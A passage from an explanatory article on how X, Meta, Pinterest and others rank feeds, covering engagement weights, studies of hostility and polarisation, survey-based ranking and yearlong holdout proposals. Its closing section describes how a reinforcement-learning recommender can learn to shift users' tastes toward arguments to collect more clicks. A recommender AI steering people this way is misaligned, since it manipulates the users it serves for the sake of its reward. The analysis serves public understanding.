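- **Repeated authors.** The author's first post in the list keeps its full score. The next ones keep 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34%, and the share never falls below 25%.
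- **Friends.** When two people follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. If the insult came from such a friend, its score would jump from 0.195 to 0.645.

The last rule resembles Facebook's attempt to reward conversation between people who know each other and has the same weakness. It gives the largest boost to the friends' posts that the user is most likely to answer, whether to congratulate them or to angrily correct them.

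X also has rules that no score can override. It checks whether a post may appear at all, and 26 of these checks don't apply when the viewer follows the author. JOPR explains that some of X's spam detectors catch a lot of spam but also flag posts that aren't spam, which matters less when the viewer doesn't follow the author. Another filter keeps certain posts about Brazil's 2026 elections out of recommendations to comply with the country's electoral law.

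### Viewing time as a target again

Narayanan's praise in 2023 was slightly too generous, because Twitter's list included the chance that a user would open a conversation and stay for at least two minutes. That behavior required a click, but the new system predicts how long someone will look at a post even if they never interact with it.

X's code has two versions of the dwell prediction. The yes-or-no forecast has a weight of zero, while each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to the score. Five predicted seconds therefore add 0.02, as much as a 4% chance of a like. JOPR calculates that 125 seconds would add as much as a certain like, but this comparison understates the effect of viewing time, since no like is certain. In the example, viewing time is the largest item in the guide's score.

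How much it contributes on real feeds depends on Phoenix's predictions, which X has not published. JOPR also warns that the model may rescale its forecasts, which would change the comparison with likes.

The guide ranks higher because it takes longer to read and the score counts viewing time. Without viewing time, the insult would lead by 0.135 to 0.124. The insult would also overtake the guide if the user viewed it for two and a half seconds longer. The return of viewing time is therefore a risk to users, but it does not prove that the feed has become worse for them.

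### Whether different weights would reduce misinformation

Li and Gao doubt that changing the weights can do much about misinformation, because a weighted sum lets one kind of response make up for another. A post that few people want to discuss can still rank highly if enough people are likely to tap "like" or "repost".

Researchers rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system from the published code and used posts from the 2024 American election to simulate how it would spread links to more and less credible websites. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility websites, compared with 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility ones.

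The researchers then tried 2,083 sets of weights. About 74% of them increased the relative exposure of low-credibility posts. The 2026 weights on replies and quotes made no statistically detectable difference and left the order of posts almost unchanged.

A different formula worked better. It multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1, which is small when the model predicts few replies and quotes:

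score = weighted sum × σ((S − θ)/c)

S is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c controls how sharply the penalty sets in. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) equals one half when S equals θ. In the simulation, this rule shifted exposure away from low-credibility posts more than any set of weights did, and Li and Gao report no loss of engagement.

However, the rule relies on replies being thoughtful. In the example above, the guide has S = 0.025 and the insult has S = 0.18. With θ = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the guide's score drops from 0.204 to 0.037 and the insult's from 0.195 to 0.162, so the rule moves the insult above the guide. Angry comments caused the same problem at Facebook.

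The results also come from simulated users and a reconstructed model, and the credibility labels apply to websites, not individual claims. The results are good evidence that changing a few weights may achieve little against misinformation, but weaker evidence that X should adopt this particular rule. They also don't show what the whole August formula does, because the analysis focuses on likes, reposts, replies and quotes and omits additions such as copied links and viewing time.

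### What outsiders cannot learn from the code

Solomon Messing, a researcher who examined the 2023 release, called it highly redacted and incomplete in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake. Narayanan pointed out that any platform could violate users' privacy by releasing the data its ranker learns from, or models trained on that data. He also thought the data mattered more than the code, because two models trained on the same behaviour with different methods will usually act more alike than two trained with the same method on different behaviour.

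X's May release includes a small, trained version of Phoenix, so anyone can run the whole process from selecting posts to ranking them. But the small model has only two layers, and its predictions show how the system works but not what X's production model would predict for a real person.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined an intermediate release from 2025 of about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they found its origin or reached something X had not published. They found thirteen such unpublished items, including the ranking models, the prompts given to Grok and the values X actually used for thirty weights that the code set to zero by default.

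The August 2026 release fills in many of the weights. It omits the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules, according to *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari, 2026). X says publishing them would help spammers and others evade the rules. This is a fair concern, but withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking how often Grok mistakes a legitimate post for spam, or whether such mistakes affect one political side more.

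How X ranks posts from paying subscribers can depend heavily on the unpublished parts of its system. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 this boost no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the author's verification status. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether the model used it to raise the score, lower it or do neither. Even the old multipliers did not measure how many more people saw a subscriber's posts because, as Narayanan noted, a score affects reach only through users' responses and the system's reactions to them.

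The 2025 code also contained a label for whether a post leaned left, right or neither. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. When logging is on, however, X records how many posts of each kind it has served to each user. The code does not show what happens to those records.

Outsiders also can't see X's live experiments. X can change its settings while the system is running and give different values to different groups of users, so two people's feeds may use different weights on the same day. Old code can also mislead readers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in parts of the 2025 release that X no longer ran. Someone who didn't check whether that code was still in use might have reported them as secret features of the current feed.

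X has introduced a page, initially as a trial for randomly chosen accounts, where some users can see any labels that limit the visibility of their accounts or posts. This should help people who suspect that X is quietly hiding their posts. Users can't learn from it whether the ranked feed is good for its readers, because that requires comparing what people see under different rankings and how they respond.

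### What users wanted to see

In February 2023, shortly before Twitter released its code, Smitha Milli led a study comparing the site's ranked feed with a chronological one. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect about twenty posts from each user's account, ten from the top of the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel about people on the other political side.

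In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants said the ranked posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected, so it is hard to defend those posts as simply what users wanted.

The researchers also built a third feed from the posts they had already collected, putting those that each user said they wanted to see at the top. This feed contained less anger, less partisan material and less hostility towards the other side, but it also tended to favour posts that agreed with the user's politics.

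The main drawback of ranking by stated preference is that it may make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer or more informative. Suppose five of the twenty posts in a user's feed come from political opponents, and three of those five are insulting. If the user says they don't want any of the five, the ranking will remove the two civil posts along with the three insulting ones. It will also keep insults aimed at the other side if the user enjoys them.

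One can reasonably argue that users are entitled to avoid politics they dislike, and that a chronological feed also tends to limit exposure to opposing views because people choose whom to follow. But that exposure may benefit other people, for example by making voters better informed, and asking users what they want cannot measure this benefit. A platform could ask a different question or reserve some places in the feed for civil posts from the other side, but it would then override some of the preferences it had set out to respect.

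The study covers only the top ten posts in each feed, and the system has changed a great deal since it was done. The ranked feed also included posts from accounts that the user did not follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of ranking with the effect of drawing on a wider pool of posts. The questions about feelings come closer to measuring harm than the questions about preference do, but they record only immediate reactions to single posts. The researchers did not assign people to different feeds and track whether their attitudes changed.

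A later audit found a similar pattern without human participants. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 synthetic accounts that researchers ran on X in 2024. Compared with the chronological Following feed, the ranked For You feed amplified toxic posts by 39.2% and polarising ones by 32.3%. Toxic posts rose by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts but did not change significantly for right-leaning accounts.

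The For You feed also amplified right-leaning posts for accounts of all political leanings. If it had learned only what each account agreed with, left-leaning accounts should have seen more left-leaning posts instead. Synthetic accounts let researchers control what each "user" does, but they have no wishes or feelings, so the audit is evidence of what X displays but can't show whether the display satisfies or harms anyone.

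### Posts that conflict with users' values

A Stanford-led study announced in August 2026 asked people what they care about in general, whereas Milli, Carroll and colleagues had asked about individual posts. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected X users and used a standard psychological scale to measure how important each person considered 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. They assessed the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds on the same scale and compared both feeds with the person's own values.

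One study found that X's For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, argued that platforms treat engagement as evidence of what people value, although people often respond because a post offends them.

X's weights make this explanation plausible, since a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, whether or not the reply is friendly. But the study does not isolate that cause. The For You and Following feeds differ in where their posts come from as well as in how X ranks them, and strangers' posts may match a user's values less closely than posts from accounts the user follows.

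Stanford HAI's account overstates the evidence when it says that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at interpreting their behaviour. Comparing two feeds can show that one matches people's values less well, but showing drift would require following the feeds over time or testing algorithms of different quality. The account also doesn't quantify the mismatch, so readers can't tell whether it is small or large.

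This is evidence about general preferences. Someone who values tradition may still want to read a post that mocks it, out of curiosity or to understand the other side. A post that conflicts with a reader's values isn't necessarily harmful, and one that appeals to those values can be false or cruel.

The researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed according to the values a user states. Epstein acknowledged that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes, the same problem as with the third feed that Milli, Carroll and colleagues built. The team also suggests promoting posts that appeal to values shared across political divides. That might keep some disagreement in the feed while making it easier to listen to, but someone would have to decide which values count as shared.

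### An experiment that moved hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much political hostility people saw, rather than trying to give them more of what they wanted. They then measured whether this altered how people felt about the other party.

The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, with 1,256 X users who volunteered. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed before it appeared, and a large language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. In one version of the experiment, the extension moved these posts down for a randomly chosen group, and in the other it made them more prominent. Control groups kept their usual order.

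Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw less of the hostile material became about two points warmer than the control group, and those who saw more of it became about two and a half points colder. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

Of the three studies, this one provides the strongest evidence of harm because the researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of the feed. The result is therefore unlikely to be explained just by people who already disliked the other party attracting more hostile posts. Feelings also moved in opposite directions when the researchers reduced and increased exposure, which supports the conclusion.

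Two points out of a hundred is a small change in one person, but the researchers compared it to roughly three years of change across the United States. If a platform could produce a two-point change in everyone by re-ordering posts, the total effect would matter. Ten days is too short to show whether the change would last. It might fade once people got used to the new feed, or grow as they had more friendly contact with the other side.

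The result also differs from that of Facebook's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed, which found no significant effect on polarisation. The two results are compatible because the chronological feed changed many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to one kind of post and measured an attitude closely connected to it. They also measured it sooner, so part of the difference may reflect a short-lived reaction.

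The experiment shows that greater exposure to hostile posts makes people colder towards the other party. It doesn't show that X's weights caused the harm, because the researchers altered the feed after X had ranked it, and the control group saw whatever mixture X had supplied. Evidence that X's ranking supplies more hostile posts has to come from comparisons such as the one by Milli, Carroll and colleagues. Together the two studies make it reasonable to think that engagement ranking on X has increased hostility somewhat, but nobody has measured the whole effect, from ranking to hostility, under the weights X published in August 2026.

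Demoting hostility also avoids some of the drawbacks of ranking by stated preference. In the earlier example of five posts from political opponents, it would demote the three insults but not the two civil posts. It would also demote insults from the user's own side, including ones the user had asked to see. A platform that did this would have to defend its definition of hostility to people who see the demoted posts as justified anger, and trust a language model to apply that definition evenly.

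## Ranking by predicted survey answers and testing over a year

The researchers who studied X could ask each volunteer about twenty posts. A platform that wants to rank by survey answers has far too many posts to ask about them all, so it has to predict most of the answers, as YouTube does for valued watchtime. This helps users only if the predictions are reasonably accurate and the answers reflect more than a passing mood. Checking the second condition can take months, but platforms usually test a change for a week or two.

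### Asking a small sample

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes the whole process for a video feed on a large social platform. Immediately after a video, the app asked some viewers how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five possible answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Other viewers got one of two more familiar questions, about whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta collected 63,708 answers about returning, 76,263 about time and 58,872 about interests, across 18 countries.

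The wording of survey questions matters a good deal. Several participants in a workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues had found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get ratings below four on a five-point scale, because most videos meet a standard as low as being worth one's time. YouTube has used a scale that starts at "not good", followed by four grades of praise up to "absolutely outstanding".

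Some platforms tried different wordings of a survey question until the answers matched the quality scores they already had. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use this method to find an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. People answer such a question sincerely, but their answers are not an independent check on the company's judgement.

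Meta showed its survey at random, including after videos the viewer had skipped. If it had asked only people who watched to the end, the model would have learned mostly from satisfied viewers.

Random selection doesn't help with people who ignore the survey. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated how likely each kind of user was to answer, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds who seldom do. They chose the weights so that respondents resembled the wider group in age, region, time on the platform and activity. An invented example shows the effect:

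| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 200 | 50 |
| Said they were likely to return | 160 | 20 |
| Weight on each answer | 5 | 20 |

Without weights, 180 of 250 answers are positive, or 72%. With weights, the share is (160 × 5 + 20 × 20)/2,000, or 60%. The correction assumes that people who don't answer feel the same as similar people who do. If only 20% of the occasional users who didn't answer would have said they were likely to return, the true share is just over 50%, and the platform can't discover this by reweighting the answers it has. It could look for warning signs in behaviour, such as non-respondents leaving more often than the respondents weighted to represent them.

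### Whether the answers predict a return

Meta first interviewed eight people in the United States, and seven of them reliably distinguished the question about returning from the other two. In the full survey, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time and at 0.58 with answers about interests, so the three questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

The researchers then tried to predict whether a user would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The basic model used 28 days of past activity, the current day's activity, the user's response to the video, and details of the video and the user. They added one survey answer at a time:

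| Information available to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. For users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance that they would return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

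The five-point gain in accuracy is weaker evidence about videos than it looks, because it may have little to do with anything a recommender controls. People know things about tomorrow that their history doesn't show, such as whether they are about to go on holiday or are thinking of deleting the app. A ranking system can't change their holiday plans, but answers about those plans will predict their behaviour better than answers about whether they enjoyed a video.

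### From answers to a ranking score

To rank videos that nobody has rated, Meta trained a logistic regression on the survey answers. It treated "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and dropped neutral answers because including them made the model worse at telling the groups apart. The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of engagement, the viewer's past activity, the topic of the video and signs of negative feedback. The model therefore predicts survey answers largely by giving new weights to data on behaviour.

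A platform can use the model's output as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the videos it scores at 0.8 get a positive answer. Dropping neutral answers from the training data makes the scores higher than the share of all viewers who answer positively. If 40 viewers in 100 say they are likely to return for more, 10 say they are unlikely and 50 are neutral, a model trained without the neutral answers learns to predict 40/50, or 0.8, although only 40% of the viewers were positive.

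Meta left most videos alone and adjusted only those with high or low predictions. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the rules are:

new score = old score + α, if p is above 0.76

new score = old score − β(0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.5. The old scores and predictions below are invented too.

| Video | Old score | p | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
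| Argument | 10.05 | 0.10 | 9.91 |
| Prank | 10.00 | 0.60 | 10.00 |
| Repair lesson | 9.80 | 0.80 | 10.10 |

The adjustment reverses the order. Meta set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted predictions would be right and the lower one to aim for 60%, so up to two in five demoted videos would have had a positive answer. Because β is below 1, the penalty cannot exceed 0.38 points. The paper doesn't report how far apart ordinary scores are, so readers can't tell whether that is a large penalty. Facebook's earlier demotions failed for some posts because the posts' scores were enormous.

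Other platforms may have less accurate models. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation picks the better of two random videos only about 56% of the time. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between kinds of post, such as cats and politics, so a model with acceptable average accuracy can still predict badly for the posts that cause most concern.

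### The 14-day test

Meta compared the adjusted ranking with the existing one in a live experiment:

| Outcome over 14 days | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

(The paper labels the changes both as percentages and as percentage points. Percentages make more sense for sessions per user, which is a count.)

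The effect on visits is tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time a year, and the confidence interval nearly includes zero. An effect this small could still be worth having on a platform with billions of users, but it is smaller than expected given how much real survey answers improved predictions of whether users would return.

The fall in complaints is bigger and much more certain, and it is the best evidence that the change improved the feed. Visits and likes did not fall. However, the model already used signs of negative feedback as inputs, and the test did not include a version that only increased the penalty for predicted complaints, which might have worked equally well without a survey. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days is too short to establish longer-run value to users.

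### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A platform can also learn without a survey how much each behaviour should count. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and infer it from what the user does. This requires one signal whose meaning they trust, which they call the anchor. For Twitter's notifications, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on notifications they value.

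A simplified version shows the idea. Let r be the probability that a user presses the button on a notification they don't value. Among notifications that got some other response, such as a retweet, all complaints must come from the unvalued ones, so:

complaint rate after a retweet = r × P(not valued, given a retweet)

P(valued, given a retweet) = 1 − (complaint rate after a retweet)/r

Milli and colleagues assume that users value half of all notifications. If the overall complaint rate is 1%, r must be 2%. If users complain about 0.3% of the notifications they retweet, the probability of value after a retweet is 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85.

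The formula gives the wrong value for clicks. People often open a notification to find out what it is before they complain, so the complaint rate after a click might be 1.5%, which gives a value of only 0.25. Milli and colleagues had this problem when their model left out the link between opening a notification and complaining about it. A click had a value of 0.316, and most behaviours appeared to be signs that the user did not value the notification. A cruder model that treated all behaviours as independent once value was known produced mostly negative probabilities, which the researchers set to zero.

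They solved this by calculating complaint rates separately for notifications that users had opened. This required knowing how often people click on things they value, which the researchers estimated from two sets of old data. They assumed that users valued none of the notifications in the first set, which had been sent at random, and half of those in the second, which an algorithm had chosen.

Suppose users click on 2% of the random notifications and 6% of the chosen ones. They then click on 2% of unvalued notifications and 10% of valued ones, so five in six clicks are on valued notifications. Among clicked notifications, r becomes 1.5% divided by one-sixth, or 9%, and a retweet now indicates value with probability 1 − 0.3/9, or about 0.97.

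With the link included, the model fitted to three days of Twitter data gave these results:

| Behaviour | Probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Turning off notifications | 0 |
| Clicking in the notifications tab | 0.652 |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0.772 |
| Clicking a link | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.948 |

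The model can also learn from combinations of behaviours. A long session gave a probability of 0.906 after the user opened a notification from the home screen, compared with 0.641 after a click in the notifications tab, where the user was already on Twitter for some other reason. An ordinary weighted sum of behaviours can't make this distinction. Engineers can refit the model when habits change, as they did when Twitter videos began to play automatically.

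The method's weak point is its assumption about random notifications. The estimated value of a click comes entirely from people clicking more on notifications the algorithm chose than on random ones. Milli and colleagues warn that if engineers had trained that algorithm to get clicks, the method would count its success at getting them as value to the user. The anchor also misses anything that people regret but don't complain about, which may be why staying on a post for 12 seconds scores higher than a reply.

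They report no results from a live test, arguing that engagement figures can't validate a measure designed to differ from engagement. They suggest checking the measure against surveys and watching whether more users complain or leave. Until someone does this, the only evidence for the model is that it ranks behaviours in a sensible order, which is a minimal requirement for a model meant to decide what people see.

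### What platform staff reported

The workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues lasted a day and brought together 18 people, including staff from seven platforms and former employees of an eighth. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. The discussion was off the record, so the paper states what participants broadly agreed on and lists whatever public evidence its authors could find. The two differ in strength:

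| Claim | What participants reported | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement brings people back | Users in long-running chronological test groups spent less time and returned less, for months or years | Time fell 3% after ten days on Facebook in 2018, and 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months in 2020; Twitter users saw 38% fewer posts a day |
| Engaging items are often of poor quality | Many platforms had found large negative correlations, especially for political and health posts | Misinformation made up half of Facebook's most-engaged posts about the 2016 American election |
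| Giving quality some weight increases retention | Participants generally believed this of many quality measures | Facebook users without several quality terms were more active after a month and less active after two years |
| Ranking by survey predictions increases retention | Several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, though not all surveys did | The authors knew of no clear public evidence |

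The public figures for the first claim measure time spent or posts seen, not whether people came back. They make the claim plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly what participants said. The comparison also involves more than predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds used many other factors and the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters.

The second claim is hard to test from what users see. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated, and a feed shows a post only if the two scores add up to at least 10. A post with a quality of 2 appears only if its engagement score is 8 or more, while a post with a quality of 9 needs only a 1 for engagement. Among the posts that appear, lower-quality posts will tend to have higher engagement because of the selection rule. Participants thought they had enough other evidence to believe the relationship was real.

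Facebook's quality holdout, described earlier, is the best evidence for running long tests. The terms against clickbait and pages full of advertisements mattered most, and after a month without them, the holdout group's impressions were about 0.4% higher. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos also looked like a mistake at first, because watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but it eventually rose.

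Meta's 14-day experiment has since added some public evidence for the last claim, though only about short-term visits. Surveys can also improve quality even if they don't increase retention. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### Pinterest's image ratings

Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, has been unusually public about using such signals. MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals* reports that they come from surveys in the app and independent assessments of quality. Pinterest worked on guidance for other companies with the University of California, Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on platform safety, according to the institute's *Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

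Kapil, Giemza and colleagues at Pinterest connect the company's surveys to a public pledge on user wellbeing that it signed in 2023. According to thenote.app's summary of the project, *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, users rate images and a model learns to predict visual quality from a numerical description of each one. The model trains on pairs of images. In the usual form of this method, engineers penalise the model for scoring the lower-rated image higher, so they don't have to decide how much better a rating of five is than a four.

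This seems to produce one score per image for everybody, whereas Meta predicts each viewer's answer. A shared score needs fewer ratings and is less easily distorted by one user's impulses. But an attractive picture can lead to a useless recipe or a misleading product page, and a model that uses only the image will not detect either problem.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

Much of the evidence is public only because an employee leaked it or a company found it convenient to publish. Moehring and colleagues, the Knight-Georgetown expert group, propose laws that would make disclosure routine. Four of the group's members also wrote the workshop paper, so the two documents don't independently support each other.

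Under the proposal, platforms would list all the data their recommenders use and roughly how much weight each prediction gets. They would report only which quarter of the range each weight falls in, since companies may call the exact numbers trade secrets. Platforms that use ordinary weighted sums would also multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its prediction, a measure of how much the prediction varies. Otherwise a company could make viewing time look unimportant by changing its units. For example, if viewing time has a weight of 1 per minute and a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the product is 3. In seconds, the weight falls to 1/60 and the standard deviation rises to 180, so the product is still 3.

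Quarters can hide large changes. When X cut the weight on replies from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, replies might have stayed in the top quarter. X has gone further by publishing the weights themselves, but it has not said how much its predictions vary, so readers can't make the group's adjustment.

Platforms would also publish the metrics they use to judge their recommender teams. A company may talk about user satisfaction while rewarding its engineers for increasing the time users spend on the platform. Auditors would have to check these metrics too, because a company could easily publish one set and use another.

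Platforms would offer users a choice of recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value. Minors would get that one by default, or a non-personalised feed if the platform did not know enough about what benefits them. Free-speech law is less of an obstacle outside the United States, so the group would make the long-term-value recommender the default for everyone there.

Each platform could decide how to measure long-term value. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) allows settings, surveys, predictions of survey answers and several other approaches, provided that the evidence includes wishes users have expressed. This flexibility suits services as different as Netflix and X, but the standard is loose enough that Meta's question about returning would probably qualify, even though it is about what people expect to do and not what they want.

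### A year-long holdout

The group's strongest check is a holdout experiment of at least 12 months. Every year, a platform would start one with a representative sample of users and freeze their version of the product, apart from urgent fixes for direct harms such as suicidal thoughts. It would compare these users with everyone else and publish the share still active at intervals, along with survey results and measures of harm. An independent auditor would review the results.

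Suppose a platform makes its feed more gripping and follows two random groups of 100,000 people, one with the old feed and one with the new.

| | Week 1 | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users, old feed | 60,000 | 59,000 | 57,000 | 56,000 |
| Daily users, new feed | 60,000 | 58,800 | 54,500 | 51,000 |
| Minutes per daily user, old feed | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes per daily user, new feed | 33 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
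| Difference in total minutes | +10% | +9.6% | +2.0% | −2.9% |

In week one, the new feed looks like a clear success. After a month, it has 200 fewer daily users than the old one, but with groups of this size, that gap could easily be chance. By month twelve, it has 5,000 (9%) fewer daily users, and total use is also lower.

Minutes per daily user stay higher throughout, because the figure leaves out everyone who has stopped coming. A company that studied only its current users would conclude that they liked the change. The comparison has to include everyone who was in the groups at the start.

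An annual holdout has other limits. It combines all of a year's changes, so if one change loses 9% of users and the rest gain 6%, the published result is a fall of about 3% with no indication of the cause. It also compares this year's feed only with last year's, so if both are too gripping, the experiment won't detect it. As in Facebook's test without reshares, people in the holdout group still see posts written for everyone else's feed.

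### Cost and gaming

Running a holdout well requires engineers to maintain an old version of the product for a year, and if the changes are good, people in the holdout group miss out on them. The Moehring group also wants auditors to check that the platform keeps retraining the old system's models, because otherwise the old feed would get steadily worse and the new one would look better by comparison.

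Platforms already log return visits, so measuring them takes little extra work. Measuring well-being takes much larger samples. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A platform needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, and about 157,000 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. If one person in twenty replies, getting 157,000 answers means asking more than three million people per group, which only the largest companies could do.

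Even long tests may find no effect. After its 2018 change, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, compared them with a group held out of the change for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. An average can also hide harm to a minority, since a 1% change overall could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Moehring and colleagues recommend including extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest users. This makes harm to those groups easier to detect but adds to the cost.

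Random surveys are harder to game than feedback buttons because nobody can volunteer to answer them. People organise to report posts they dislike, and some platforms respond by limiting how much any one user's reports can count. Creators could still adapt to the survey question. If a feed rewards videos that make people say they will come back for more, creators could end each video on a cliffhanger.

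### Habit and benefit

The most serious objection to all this, which Agarwal and colleagues' method also faced, is that people return to things that do them no good. Stray defended retention to Hendrix by arguing that someone who comes back to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it. This is a fair reply to people who think engagement is worthless, because people do abandon products they find useless. But it doesn't rule out that people return out of habit, and the smartphone experiment by Allcott and colleagues gave some evidence that they do. People may also return because their friends or customers are there and nowhere else.

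This problem particularly affects Meta's survey question. Someone who opens the app every night without thinking can truthfully answer "very likely" after a video they would rather not have seen. People know their own habits, so their answers would predict next-day visits just as well if all of those visits were habitual.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute offers a partial remedy. It treats regret and a reported loss of self-control as signs that a platform is failing its users, however often they return. Suppose a new feed has more daily users than the old one after a year. If the share of users who say they use the app more than they want to is still 20%, the new feed is probably more useful. If it has risen to 30%, some of the extra visits are probably habit.

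Platforms would also have to survey the people who left. In the holdout example, many of the 5,000 missing users may have quit because they regretted the time they spent. A survey inside the app can't reach them, so the regret it measures could fall as the feed gets worse. A survey sent to everyone in the original groups would avoid this problem. Moehring and colleagues require surveys in their holdouts but let each platform choose the questions, so a company could comply without asking about regret.

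## Recommenders that can learn to change their users

Asking people whether they regret their time in an app works only if they still have the preferences the feed was supposed to serve. Someone who has spent a year on a feed full of arguments may have come to like arguments, and so would report no regret. Every recommender influences people a little, since nobody can develop a taste for things they never come across. The more specific worry is that a recommender could learn to change its users because changing them raises its score.

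### One click or many

The rankers described so far predict how a user will respond to an item and sort by that prediction. Even a ranker that predicts next-day visits scores each item separately. Reinforcement learning works differently. It is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and gradually finds a rule, called a policy, that collects as much reward as possible over many steps. In a recommender, an action is an item or a slate, and the reward is usually a click or something similar. The system maximises:

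return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the next recommendation, r₂ the reward from the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is zero, only the next response counts, but if it is close to one, the system can accept a poor response now in exchange for better ones later. This is useful, for example, when the system shows a new user a varied selection to find out what they like.

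Suppose a system makes two recommendations to a user who starts with a 0.5 chance of clicking a repair lesson and a 0.3 chance of clicking an argument between strangers. Being shown one argument makes the user more interested in arguments, which raises the chance of clicking the next one to 0.8. These numbers are invented.

| Plan | First click | Second click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson, then lesson | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
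| Lesson, then argument | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Argument, then lesson | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Argument, then argument | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A system that maximises the next click shows two lessons, while one that maximises total clicks shows two arguments if γ is above two-thirds. With ten recommendations and no discounting, the gap widens to 7.5 clicks for arguments against 5 for lessons, because the system loses clicks on the first recommendation but gains them on the other nine. A system can also gain clicks by making a user more predictable. If someone wants one of two kinds of video depending on their mood, the system will often guess wrong, and it can avoid those mistakes by narrowing the person's interests to one kind.

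Nothing in the reward mentions the user's tastes, and no engineer has to intend the result.

### Five simulated voters

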